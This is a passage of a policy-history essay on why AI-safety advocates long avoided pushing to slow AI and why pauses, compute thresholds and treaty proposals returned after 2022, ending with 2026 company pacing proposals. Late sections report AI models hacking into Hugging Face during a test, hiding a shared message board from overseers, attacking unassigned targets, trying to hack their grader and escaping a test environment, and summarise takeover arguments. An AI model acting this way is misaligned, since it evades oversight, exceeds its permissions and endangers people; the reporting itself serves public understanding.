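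### What would have happened anyway

Governments were competing over AI well before the Extropians' mailing list, where people later debated it, opened in 1991. Japan began a ten-year project in 1982 to build intelligent "fifth generation" computers. American experts warned that their country would fall behind, and in 1983 the Pentagon's research agency started a programme that spent about $1 billion on machine intelligence over the next decade.

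Companies did not need the idea of a singleton to compete either. In February 2016, Brockman reported that Facebook was paying one engineer $800,000 a year, and that Google paid Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI wanted to hire, $165,000 plus $600,000 in shares. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 while working on translation. After ChatGPT appeared, Google and Microsoft rushed out rival products because they saw a threat to internet search, one of the most profitable businesses in the world. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) lists commercial and national competition among the lenses through which the company views AI, and also proposes limits on superintelligence.

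In the most thorough attempt to weigh great-power rivalry against the influence of AI safety experts, Daniel Kalish's thesis compared the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. Kalish asked why a transnational movement with many of the attributes of an epistemic community had so little lasting influence. In the United States, the Biden administration was initially open to safety rules, but political division, pressure for deregulation and a wish to deploy AI for strategic advantage then pushed them aside. In China, members of the community took part in official institutions and the state endorsed ethical principles, but it put ideological conformity and national security first. Kalish concluded that governments can sideline even a strong body of experts when its agenda conflicts with their competition for power.

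The comparison partly provides what Haas wanted, since the early circle began in America and Britain and had far fewer ties to Beijing. If the circle's ideas had been the main cause of competitive policy, we would expect less competitive policy in China. But Kalish found that security and rivalry limited safety policy in both countries. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because there are only two cases and they influence each other.

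The circle's ideas may still have had an effect despite Kalish's finding, which concerned whether the movement got the policies it wanted. An official can reject an expert's advice and still accept his picture of the danger, as Vance may have done. Following advice to be careful requires a government to make sacrifices, whereas the claim that AI will bring enormous power suits people who already want more power.

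| Claimed link | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The early circle helped DeepMind to find money | Documented | Thiel and Tallinn supported both DeepMind and the Singularity Institute |
| First-mover beliefs determined DeepMind's strategy | Plausible | Legg held similar beliefs, but no internal record connects them to decisions |
| The argument for a better first mover led to OpenAI | Documented | Altman's posts and emails of 2015 |
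| The same argument made OpenAI a for-profit company | Plausible | Fear of Google's AGI and the ordinary cost of competing point the same way |
| It explains Anthropic's place at the frontier | Documented in part | The company gives a competitive reason, but also a research reason that does not need it |
| *Situational Awareness* drew on early ideas | Documented | It builds on Good's intelligence explosion |
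| That essay caused American policy | Unsupported | Similar language and timing, with no record of officials giving it as their reason |
| Early arguments against regulation caused the deregulation of 2025 | Unsupported | Sacks rejected their main premise, and business and rivalry with China are enough to explain it |

The assumption had the most influence where a few founders could act on it with their own money. It had the least where a government already had other reasons to act. OpenAI would probably not have begun when and how it did without the early arguments about AI risk, but the United States would very probably have tried to stay ahead of China in AI even without the idea of a singleton.

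## What besides argument kept slowing down off the agenda until 2022?

In 2015 Sam Altman decided that nobody could stop AI development, and he proposed a company instead. Most people who feared human extinction from AI behaved as if they agreed with him. Between about 2012 and 2022 they founded institutes, studied alignment, advised AI companies and often joined them, but hardly any campaigned to slow AI down. The first-mover argument explains part of this, but these people also had friends, employers, reputations and donors to think about.

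### A complaint from inside

Katja Grace, who led the online discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, later ran AI Impacts, a small group that studies the future of AI. On 22 December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, she wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) that people worried about extinction had historically "dismissed and ignored" strategies for slowing AI and had accepted only a weaker rule against speeding it up. By slowing AI she meant reducing progress in general, moving money and people from riskier work to safer work, or halting some kinds of work until researchers were confident that it was safe.

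Grace's main complaint was that people were less ambitious about slowing AI down than about technical safety research. For about fifteen years, they had tried to work out how to build a perfectly good superintelligence, and knowing that this was enormously hard made them try harder. But when somebody proposed slowing down, they dropped the subject once difficulties came up. Grace compared this to inviting a friend to the beach and hearing that a package is coming, that it might be windy and that a jacket needs washing. She wrote that if people had treated technical safety research the same way, Yudkowsky would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up.

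Yudkowsky had treated Hibbard's plan for regulation in much the same way in 2003, so Grace was describing an old habit. But her evidence was mostly private conversations, which nobody else can check. She said she had only "a one-person window" into a large community, and that things might be different in Washington or even in other conversations in Berkeley. She was also unsure whether any particular attempt to slow AI would be wise, and mainly wanted people to think about it.

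### Alexander's case for keeping the peace

In August 2022, Scott Alexander published a strong defence of the existing approach, *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* He wrote that readers of his AI safety posts asked him this question more than any other. He asked them to imagine a "fossil fuel community" in which oil executives and environmental activists went to the same parties and sometimes swapped jobs. People who built AI and people who feared it already mixed in this way, and he thought they had good reasons to.

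Alexander argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most damage to those whose people could be shamed, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders gave in or their staff resigned, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook and Salesforce, which he thought cared less about safety. He asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to build a superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build one in 2044. He thought OpenAI would probably try whatever safety methods researchers had by then, even if they took time and money, but Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had called warnings about extinction irresponsible. An American law would bind Facebook too, but not China, which might then build a superintelligence in 2048.

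Safety researchers also needed the goodwill of the companies, which paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. One group was trying to get all the companies to adopt a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and Demis Hassabis sometimes said that he might slow DeepMind down as it approached superintelligence. Most AI researchers outside safety were students, academics or open-source programmers, and they had neutral or friendly views of safety work. Alexander feared that if safety advocates tried to stop these researchers' work, they would come to see the advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, and fewer would switch to safety research.

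This is a good argument against a public campaign by a small movement with few other allies, but a less convincing one against slowing AI by other means. Alexander acknowledged several of its limits. He had made up the dates, and if the real choice was between 2030 and 2060, thirty extra years of research might matter more than who came first. He could also imagine laws that the leading companies would welcome, such as one that allowed only three of them to work on AGI and made them do it slowly. When he told policy specialists that an agreement with China sounded really hard, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

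Nobody ran the campaign he warned against, so no one knows what effect it would have had. Three months later OpenAI, one of the companies he hoped would be careful, released ChatGPT and started a commercial race.

### Grace's answers

Grace collected Alexander's objections along with others that she had heard over many months.

| Reason for not slowing AI | Grace's answer |
|---|---|
| Careless companies or China would win | Racing makes sense only if the winner has a good chance of surviving |
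| The whole world would have to agree | Stigma, better information and similar national laws can change behaviour without a treaty |
| Nobody could convince enough people | The median AI researcher in surveys already saw a 5–10% chance of extinction, and convincing ten heads of laboratories might be enough |
| Delay would gain only a few years | A few years allow more research and give politics time to change |
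| Regulators do not understand AI | Obstructing an activity takes much less understanding than steering it |
| AI researchers would feel betrayed | Many of them share the worry, and people outside the safety movement can act too |
| Fast progress now may be smoother and therefore safer | This could go either way |

She described three two-player games to answer the objection about races. In an arms race, a player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. In a "suicide race", both players lose 10 units if either of them builds, and anyone who builds loses 1 more. The third game is equally likely to end like either of the first two. The table gives one player's average payoff.

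| What the players do | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

A player should always build in the arms race and never build in the suicide race. With a 50% chance of disaster, each player should make the same choice as the other. On these payoffs, building is the better choice whatever the rival does when the chance of disaster is below 45%, and the worse choice when it is above 90%.

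Grace had made up the payoffs, and extinction would surely be a loss more than ten times as large as the cost of building the AI. If extinction is a loss of 100 units instead of 10, a player should hold back alongside a cautious rival whenever the chance of disaster is above about 8%. But the 90% figure for a rival who is certain to build stays the same, because in this game a second builder adds no danger. The game therefore strongly supports restraint by both sides but gives little support to restraint by one side alone.

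Grace used a more detailed model to argue that even a determined rival is not always a reason to hurry. In her example, an AI built without any safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts everything into speed. A player who does the same has an even chance of winning. A player who puts everything into safety is certain to lose, but half of that safety work also makes the rival's AI safer. If the danger falls in proportion to the safety work, the risk drops from 7% to 3.5%. Safety was the better choice in the model even though the rival was more likely to misuse a victory. This result depends on the rival using the other player's safety research.

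Her answer about regulators addresses part of Yudkowsky's 2001 objection that officials would write bad ideas about AI design into law. She pointed out that ignorant rules slow industries all the time, usually by accident. But such rules don't slow all work equally, and a badly written one could hold up safety research or exempt the military projects that worried Yudkowsky most.

Grace also denied that restraint was radical. The American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s until the 2000s, even though strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year. Scientists paused early experiments on recombining DNA and then agreed on rules for them. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, and this restraint didn't require a treaty. These cases show that people can hold back valuable technologies for decades, but none of them was expected to give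 its owner military dominance. She also listed nuclear weapons, but governments limited their spread only after several countries had built them.

### Slowing down under other names

Miles Brundage, who had written *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, agreed with many of Grace's points but thought her title did not fit them. Her suggestions included limiting access to computing power, moving researchers to safety work, restraining the release of new systems and raising the alarm. Brundage replied that these were very different things and that "many are happening already". He would define slowing AI as reducing the rate at which its best or average abilities improved worldwide, whether or not anyone released the systems. He agreed that few people were working on that, but thought many of Grace's arguments were really arguments for AI policy in general.

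Grace had partly anticipated this criticism. She wrote that people seriously considered some versions of the idea under other names, such as "differential progress", as well as plans to coordinate a slowdown later. But she thought they avoided saying directly that they wanted to slow AI now. She and Brundage therefore agreed more than they appeared to. Both accepted that policy work existed but that little of it aimed to slow the growth of AI's abilities.

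Brundage disclosed in a different discussion that he worked at OpenAI. In another comment, he wrote that there was plenty of room for more restraint without stopping all releases or seriously harming the laboratories' interests. He may have been right, and such restraint could make products safer, but it was also the kind that someone inside a laboratory could most easily recommend. A policy researcher could spend years improving the rules for releasing models without ever asking whether the company should train the next one.

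### An ethnography of AI safety

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher then at Princeton University, began studying the AI safety community with four colleagues in 2022. They started with the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Ahmed had met members of the community while studying at Berkeley, and she wanted to know how a sudden flow of money would affect a close-knit group. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their study as an ethnography, which is based on observing how a group behaves, and says it found a heavy reliance on trust and reputation and a danger that everyone would come to think alike.

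Ahmed and her colleagues examined four places where people joined the community or produced its knowledge:

- web forums and career advice;
- forecasts of AI progress;
- safety research;
- prize competitions.

Careers advice, available jobs and forecasting could each influence which strategies people took seriously. Ahmed explained in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours judged problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness, and that its job board listed work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. PauseAI, the best-known group campaigning for a halt, was founded in 2023, so a student who wanted to do such work in 2021 had no obvious place to apply. Forecasters tried to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, which can make the date seem fixed when laws could change it.

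Prizes let donors choose which questions people addressed, though donors weren't always looking for agreement. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to people who could change its mind about the future of AI.

The study is good evidence of how newcomers learned what counted as useful work, and of who funded that work. It was not designed to explain why people neglected slowing down, and it cannot establish that anybody lost a grant or a job for proposing a slowdown. Testing that would require data on rejected applications, or a comparison with a similar community that had different donors.

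Ahmed is also a critic of the people she studied. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she called their ideas "pretty niche" and objected to their influence on journalists and policymakers. Her group's paper appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the online journal First Monday. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors had contributors review one another's papers, partly because earlier reviewers had discouraged criticism of the field. The paper may therefore have faced few sceptical readers. Even so, Ahmed told Overthink that most of her interviewees were "very earnest", which counts against the idea that they talked about safety only to get money or jobs.

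### A shared argument, often taken on trust

The first-mover argument and similar arguments are the best-documented reason for the neglect of slowing down. In 2022 Yudkowsky still maintained that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace replied that the extra year might be well worth having, since everyone else on Earth could use it to work on the problem.

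An argument can also spread through a community because people trust whoever made it. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Four thought many people in the movement did not think enough for themselves, and some blamed deference to a few leaders such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. Three said the movement had long underestimated what public opinion and policy could achieve. One of them, Jamie Bernardi, attributed this to distrust of governments and too little faith that people could solve coordination problems.

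These numbers are minimums because McLean did not raise every subject with everyone. His sample was small and partly depended on whom he could easily reach. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised it. All the interviews took place after ChatGPT had changed the politics of AI, which may have affected what people remembered as a mistake.

Grace noticed that people around her tended to treat a rule as worthless if it missed one dangerous project, and a temporary delay as no delay at all. This habit of thought may have come from the same argument, and it makes sense only if the first superintelligence decides everything. She also reported that people moved towards her view when she argued with them. If her impression was right, some of them had not held their objections very firmly.

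### Friends and employers

Safety advocates had worked hard to win the respect of AI researchers. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought the two groups together at a conference in Puerto Rico. The resulting open letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and Hassabis and Legg signed it. They would have been much less likely to sign an appeal to slow down.

Some of the ties were personal. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation led by Holden Karnofsky, gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The foundation hoped the partnership would give it some influence over how OpenAI handled safety. In its account of the grant, it disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure is good evidence that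 these people were close, but it doesn't show whether friendship changed anyone's opinion about slowing AI.

Alexander's essay is more direct evidence, because he openly gave the alliance with the companies as a reason to leave them alone. Grace accepted that the companies might punish safety advocates who pushed for delay, but she objected to calling this a betrayal. She argued that nobody has a moral right to endanger the world, so asking AI researchers to be careful does not wrong them.

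Five of McLean's interviewees thought the existence of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was probably bad, and three thought the safety movement was too close to these companies. One of the five, Daniel Filan, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, it would seem that something had gone wrong. McLean added that employees might want their own company to reach AGI first, and that contracts limited what they could say about the company, in some cases for life.

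But people may become friends and colleagues because they already agree. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an AI Impacts blog post replying to Alexander, argued that safety researchers and AI developers hoped for the same technological utopia, considered AGI the best way to reach it, and differed mainly over how hard it would be to make AGI safe. Most environmentalists, by contrast, do not think the future should run on fossil fuels. The post compared AI safety researchers to the minority of environmentalists who want cleaner coal and safer pipelines, and who might well go to parties with oil executives.

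If that is right, shared hopes explain both the friendships and the reluctance to slow down. It would help to know whether people changed their minds about slowing AI after joining a laboratory, but neither McLean's interviews nor Ahmed's study followed the same people over time.

### The fear of looking like Luddites

The early circle grew out of a movement that loved technology, and Grace thought that some of its successors found it painful to seem to side with the Luddites. Some also had a personal stake, since anyone who expects a good superintelligence to cure ageing may fear dying during a twenty-year delay. Others found the problem of designing a mind too interesting to give up. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, told McLean that people had persuaded themselves that the work they enjoyed was the best way to save the world.

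Grace believed the phrase "slowing down AI" also made people think of sabotage or terrorism instead of, say, lobbying laboratories to agree on when to delay a release. She agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. In Bachrach and Baratz's terms, this would be a non-decision.

The evidence for this explanation is thinner, since few people write that they abandoned a policy because it embarrassed them. Grace quoted the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected that trying to slow AI through regulation would fail and would make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". His remark is evidence that the label worried people, but it doesn't show that he rejected the idea out of loyalty to technology. He was predicting how others would react, which is reasonable to consider when choosing a strategy.

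The taboo was also far from complete. Alexander linked to two earlier posts arguing for slowing or containing AI, and he wrote that the movement asked itself about the subject "a lot". Grace thought the Luddite label made no sense anyway. She argued that refusing a technology likely to kill everyone is about as Luddite as refusing radioactive toothpaste.

### A few large donors

Money for AI safety came from very few people. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, relied mainly on Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn was another important donor. Bankman-Fried's fund opened in February 2022 and collapsed with his company that November. Ahmed told Hendrix that the fund had paid for some computer science professors to take a semester off teaching and do safety research, and that some of them treated the money as an ordinary grant.

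The same circle also invested in AI companies. Anthropic raised $580 million in 2022, and Alexander wrote that most of it came from rationalists and effective altruists who believed in its promise of safety. About $500 million came from Bankman-Fried's businesses. In that one round, people who wanted AI to be safe put far more into a company building it than the Future Fund ever gave away.

At least one important grant-maker had seen advantages in speed. Nick Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy and later head of the Future Fund, wrote in 2015 that faster progress towards advanced AI could easily reduce the world's overall exposure to extreme catastrophes, because AI might help prevent other catastrophes. But he based this on a simple interpretation of some survey results, and Grace wrote in 2022 that she had not heard the argument recently.

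There is less evidence that donors kept slowing down off the agenda. In 2024 Ahmed told Overthink that the people who wanted to "stop it all" were not particularly well funded, but she gave no figures. Open Philanthropy did pay for policy research. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, whose staff studied, among other things, how export controls could limit China's ability to make advanced chips. Grace thanked Tallinn, Beckstead and Luke Muehlhauser, who by then worked at Open Philanthropy, for their help with her essay. This suggests that people involved in funding were willing to discuss the subject by 2022, though not that they agreed with her.

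Donors may have received few proposals to slow AI, and people may have written few because they expected donors to reject them. Lists of successful grants don't show which explanation is right, because they omit applications that donors rejected or that people never sent.

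## Why did pauses, compute limits and treaties return after 2022?

In December 2022, Grace published her complaint that slowing down AI was a neglected option. It was out of date within three months. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute had asked only for more safety research in its 2015 open letter, but eight days after the release it published another, asking AI laboratories to pause.

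### The letter of March 2023

The signers called on every laboratory to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments would impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, the textbook author Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

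The proposal specified how long the pause should last and who had to act, but nobody had defined "more powerful". OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and training method secret, so an outsider could not have told whether a new model was more powerful, and there was no inspector to check. No leading laboratory paused. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, objected that only governments could enforce such a pause, and that governments should not halt a technology they did not understand.

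Even Grace said she was still considering whether slowing AI was a good idea and what it should look like, since delaying training runs is different from delaying releases. She said this in Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an interview after the letter appeared. A company that delays only its releases can keep building stronger models in private.

The letter did make the subject respectable. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

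### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky did not sign the March letter, because he thought it asked for too little. In *Time* magazine on 29 March he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted to cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. He also wanted governments to track every graphics processor sold and be ready to bomb a data centre operating outside the rules, even at the risk of war.

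Yudkowsky's technical reason was that AI's abilities were "running vastly, vastly ahead of progress in AI alignment", and he thought that making a superhuman AI safe could easily take another thirty years. His political reason was that, according to friends, people outside the industry tended to respond to first hearing about the danger by saying, "maybe we should not build AGI, then". He found this saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of talking to the industry, and it gave him "a tiny flash of hope".

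The dates help separate these reasons. MIRI admitted in December 2020 that its main line of research had largely failed, and in April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem. Yet that June he still argued in *AGI Ruin* that people could not simply decide not to build AGI, because "GPUs are everywhere" and researchers kept publishing better algorithms. By March 2023, he wanted governments to track GPUs.

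The chip industry had hardly changed in those nine months, but ChatGPT had appeared and the public had reacted to it. GPT-4 also strengthened the evidence that the most capable systems would need very large clusters of chips, which are easier to find than individual chips. So the failure of alignment research explains why Yudkowsky gave up on building a safe AI first, but the public's reaction better explains why he came to think a halt was worth asking for.

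His new plan answered some of his old objections and overrode others.

| Yudkowsky's objection in 2001 | His position in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Officials would write bad ideas about AI design into law | A ceiling on computing power requires no theory of AI design |
| Some state, faction or hacker would carry on | Governments should track chips and use force against illegal data centres |
| Progress would bring AI within reach of less capable groups | The ceiling should fall as training methods improve |
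| A failed ban would put careless projects in the lead | Nobody is careful enough, so it matters little who leads |

In 2001, Yudkowsky believed that one machine would decide everyone's future, and this first-mover effect was his reason for helping a careful team finish first. He still believed in the effect in 2023, but by then he expected the machine to kill everyone, no matter who built it.

This also changes the arithmetic of delay. On his illustrative figures of 2001, a 20% risk from going ahead and 60% after a failed delay, a delay needed a two-thirds chance of success. Suppose instead that going ahead carries a 95% risk and a failed delay a 99% risk. The break-even chance is then only

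1 − 95/99 ≈ 4%

Someone that pessimistic should attempt a treaty even if it will almost certainly fail. Someone who still thinks the risk is 20% has much less reason to, and many people who opposed a halt in 2023 had not changed their estimate of the risk.

### MIRI's campaign

MIRI was founded in 2000 to build a superintelligence, but by January 2024 it was trying to stop anyone from building one. That month it put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, said it did so because alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and because the public and officials had become more willing to listen.

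Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller in September 2025. They argue that engineers adjust billions of numbers until an AI behaves well, rather than writing its goals directly. The drives that produce this good behaviour may produce different behaviour once the system has more options. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, after which people invented sweeteners that supply none. In their view, a superintelligence with unintended goals would have reasons to take resources that people need, and people would not get a second attempt.

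The philosopher William MacAskill, like other critics, thought the book relied too heavily on an analogy with evolution. Engineers can examine a model, change its training and try again, but nothing guided evolution in this way. He also thought the argument assumed a sudden jump from weak systems to overwhelming ones, making lessons from the weak ones useless. This is the old dispute about takeoff, because people get further attempts if the jump is small enough.

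In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a shorter appeal for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in". Well over 100,000 people have signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, but also President Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The institute's executive director had made the case at length that March in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), which proposed to "close the gates" to both AGI and superintelligence and build other kinds of AI instead.

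The October statement reached a much wider range of people than the 2023 letter, partly because it was less specific. It did not define superintelligence in a way an inspector could measure, so a company could always describe its next model as an assistant.

A month later, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI supplied the missing details in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor smaller ones above 10²². Outside estimates put GPT-4's training run at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the limit. Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored buildings.

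The two limits work together. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of full speed perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a hidden cluster just within the rule would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen of these chips cost roughly half a million dollars, so the rule would not affect most hobbyists.

Better algorithms could still make it possible to build a dangerous system with less computing power, so the draft also bans some research. That brings back limits on knowledge, the weakest part of Joy's proposal, and policing researchers is harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will for any of this. But they did have a concrete scenario, which Yudkowsky had told Leitl he lacked.

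### How counting operations became law

A rule about computing power has to rest on a link between computing power and danger. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found a surprisingly regular one. They measured a model's "loss", which is lower when the model predicts text better, and found that it was roughly proportional to *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>, where *C* is the computing power used in training. A tenfold increase therefore multiplied the loss by

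10<sup>−0.05</sup> ≈ 0.89

or cut it by about 11%. Officials did not need to understand how a model worked to know that a much larger training run would probably produce a more capable one.

Such runs were also expensive and depended on very few suppliers. Altman said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Nvidia designed most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML made the machines that print their finest features. Hibbard had noticed in 2003 that chip factories were scarce, but by 2022 they were much scarcer.

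The first important rules came from the American government, which acted mainly for military reasons, not out of fear of extinction. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, it restricted exports of fast AI chips to China. Its officials already had a way to define the chips and a list of the companies that made them. In March 2023, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, by the Harvard computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, described how chips might record enough about their work for inspectors to detect a forbidden training run.

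When governments wanted to act on AI in 2023, a threshold for training compute was therefore nearly ready. President Biden's October order set its reporting threshold above the compute used to train any model known at the time. In December, European negotiators agreed on a threshold one-tenth as high.

The laws have since diverged. By late 2026 Congress had passed nothing to replace Biden's order, which President Trump had revoked. Since August 2025, European law has required a company whose model passes the threshold to notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents, though the company may argue that its model is an exception. The law lets the Commission fine such companies from August 2026. California's law carries fines of up to $1 million for each violation, and a similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027.

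None of these laws prohibits training a model. Legislators adopted the measure that supporters of a pause wanted, training compute, but used it to determine when developers must file paperwork. The paperwork has some value, since a government cannot enforce a limit on training runs it does not know about. But even modest rules met resistance. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill that applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

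### The companies ask for brakes

Until 2026 the people asking for a slowdown were mostly outside the leading companies. In July 2026 more than a thousand of the companies' own employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a number that later rose to 1,386. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not yet ask for the slowdown itself. Their reasons were that their employers might soon automate AI research and that no company or country could safely hold back alone. One signer, Ilya Sutskever, wanted the tools to exist before anyone needed them.

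According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI replied that the world might need to slow AI "at some point in the future". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, that same month published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040.

Then the public learned that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. Investigators found that models in training had shared what amounted to a message board for months without OpenAI noticing. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that this discovery left many people far more alarmed. The employees wrote their statement before this news, so the incident cannot have caused it.

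A swarm of AI agents helped change Amodei's mind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) describes how the agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. His other reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments.

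Amodei added that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023. He questioned what researchers would have done with the extra time, and compared studying alignment in such weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Yudkowsky had pressed Leitl on a similar point in 2000. Amodei's argument is reasonable for laboratory research, since the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents. But governments could have used the three years to train inspectors and test ways of verifying an agreement. The employees were still asking for these tools in 2026.

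That September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped its test environment. On 29 September technology executives gathered at the White House for an agreement on superintelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and reports that officials were considering making these commitments binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

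On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, Anthropic and OpenAI both went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law with five parts:

- companies assess the risks of each new frontier model;
- government agencies or licensed testers examine it;
- independent evaluators get roughly the access of an employee;
- companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones;
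- the government has powers to pace progress at the frontier.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which he called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its files, and no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

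### How much time the measures gain

The AI Futures Project put these measures into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic delayed only one training run, its researchers can keep finding better methods in the meantime, and its competitors did not stop.

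The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because gaining time for the world was not the main purpose. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft whether or not it delays superintelligence. But the comparison shows how much a company can give up in a race without slowing it.

Waiting periods do more. The table combines Lifland's estimates with those in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

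| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model too, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. Lifland also assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

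A wait applies to each new generation of models, and Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that six more generations would be needed. Waiting fourteen days for each would add up to 84 days, but the modelled delay is less than half that because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and compared Amodei's offer to slowing to 85.

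Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, based on Gould and Bostock's figures.

### What a limit would measure

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Hibbard's 2003 plan was more complete on these points.

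They did suggest a measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before. A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Its perplexity is low if it gave high probabilities to the words that did come next. For *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*<sub>*N*</sub>, the loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>) / *N*

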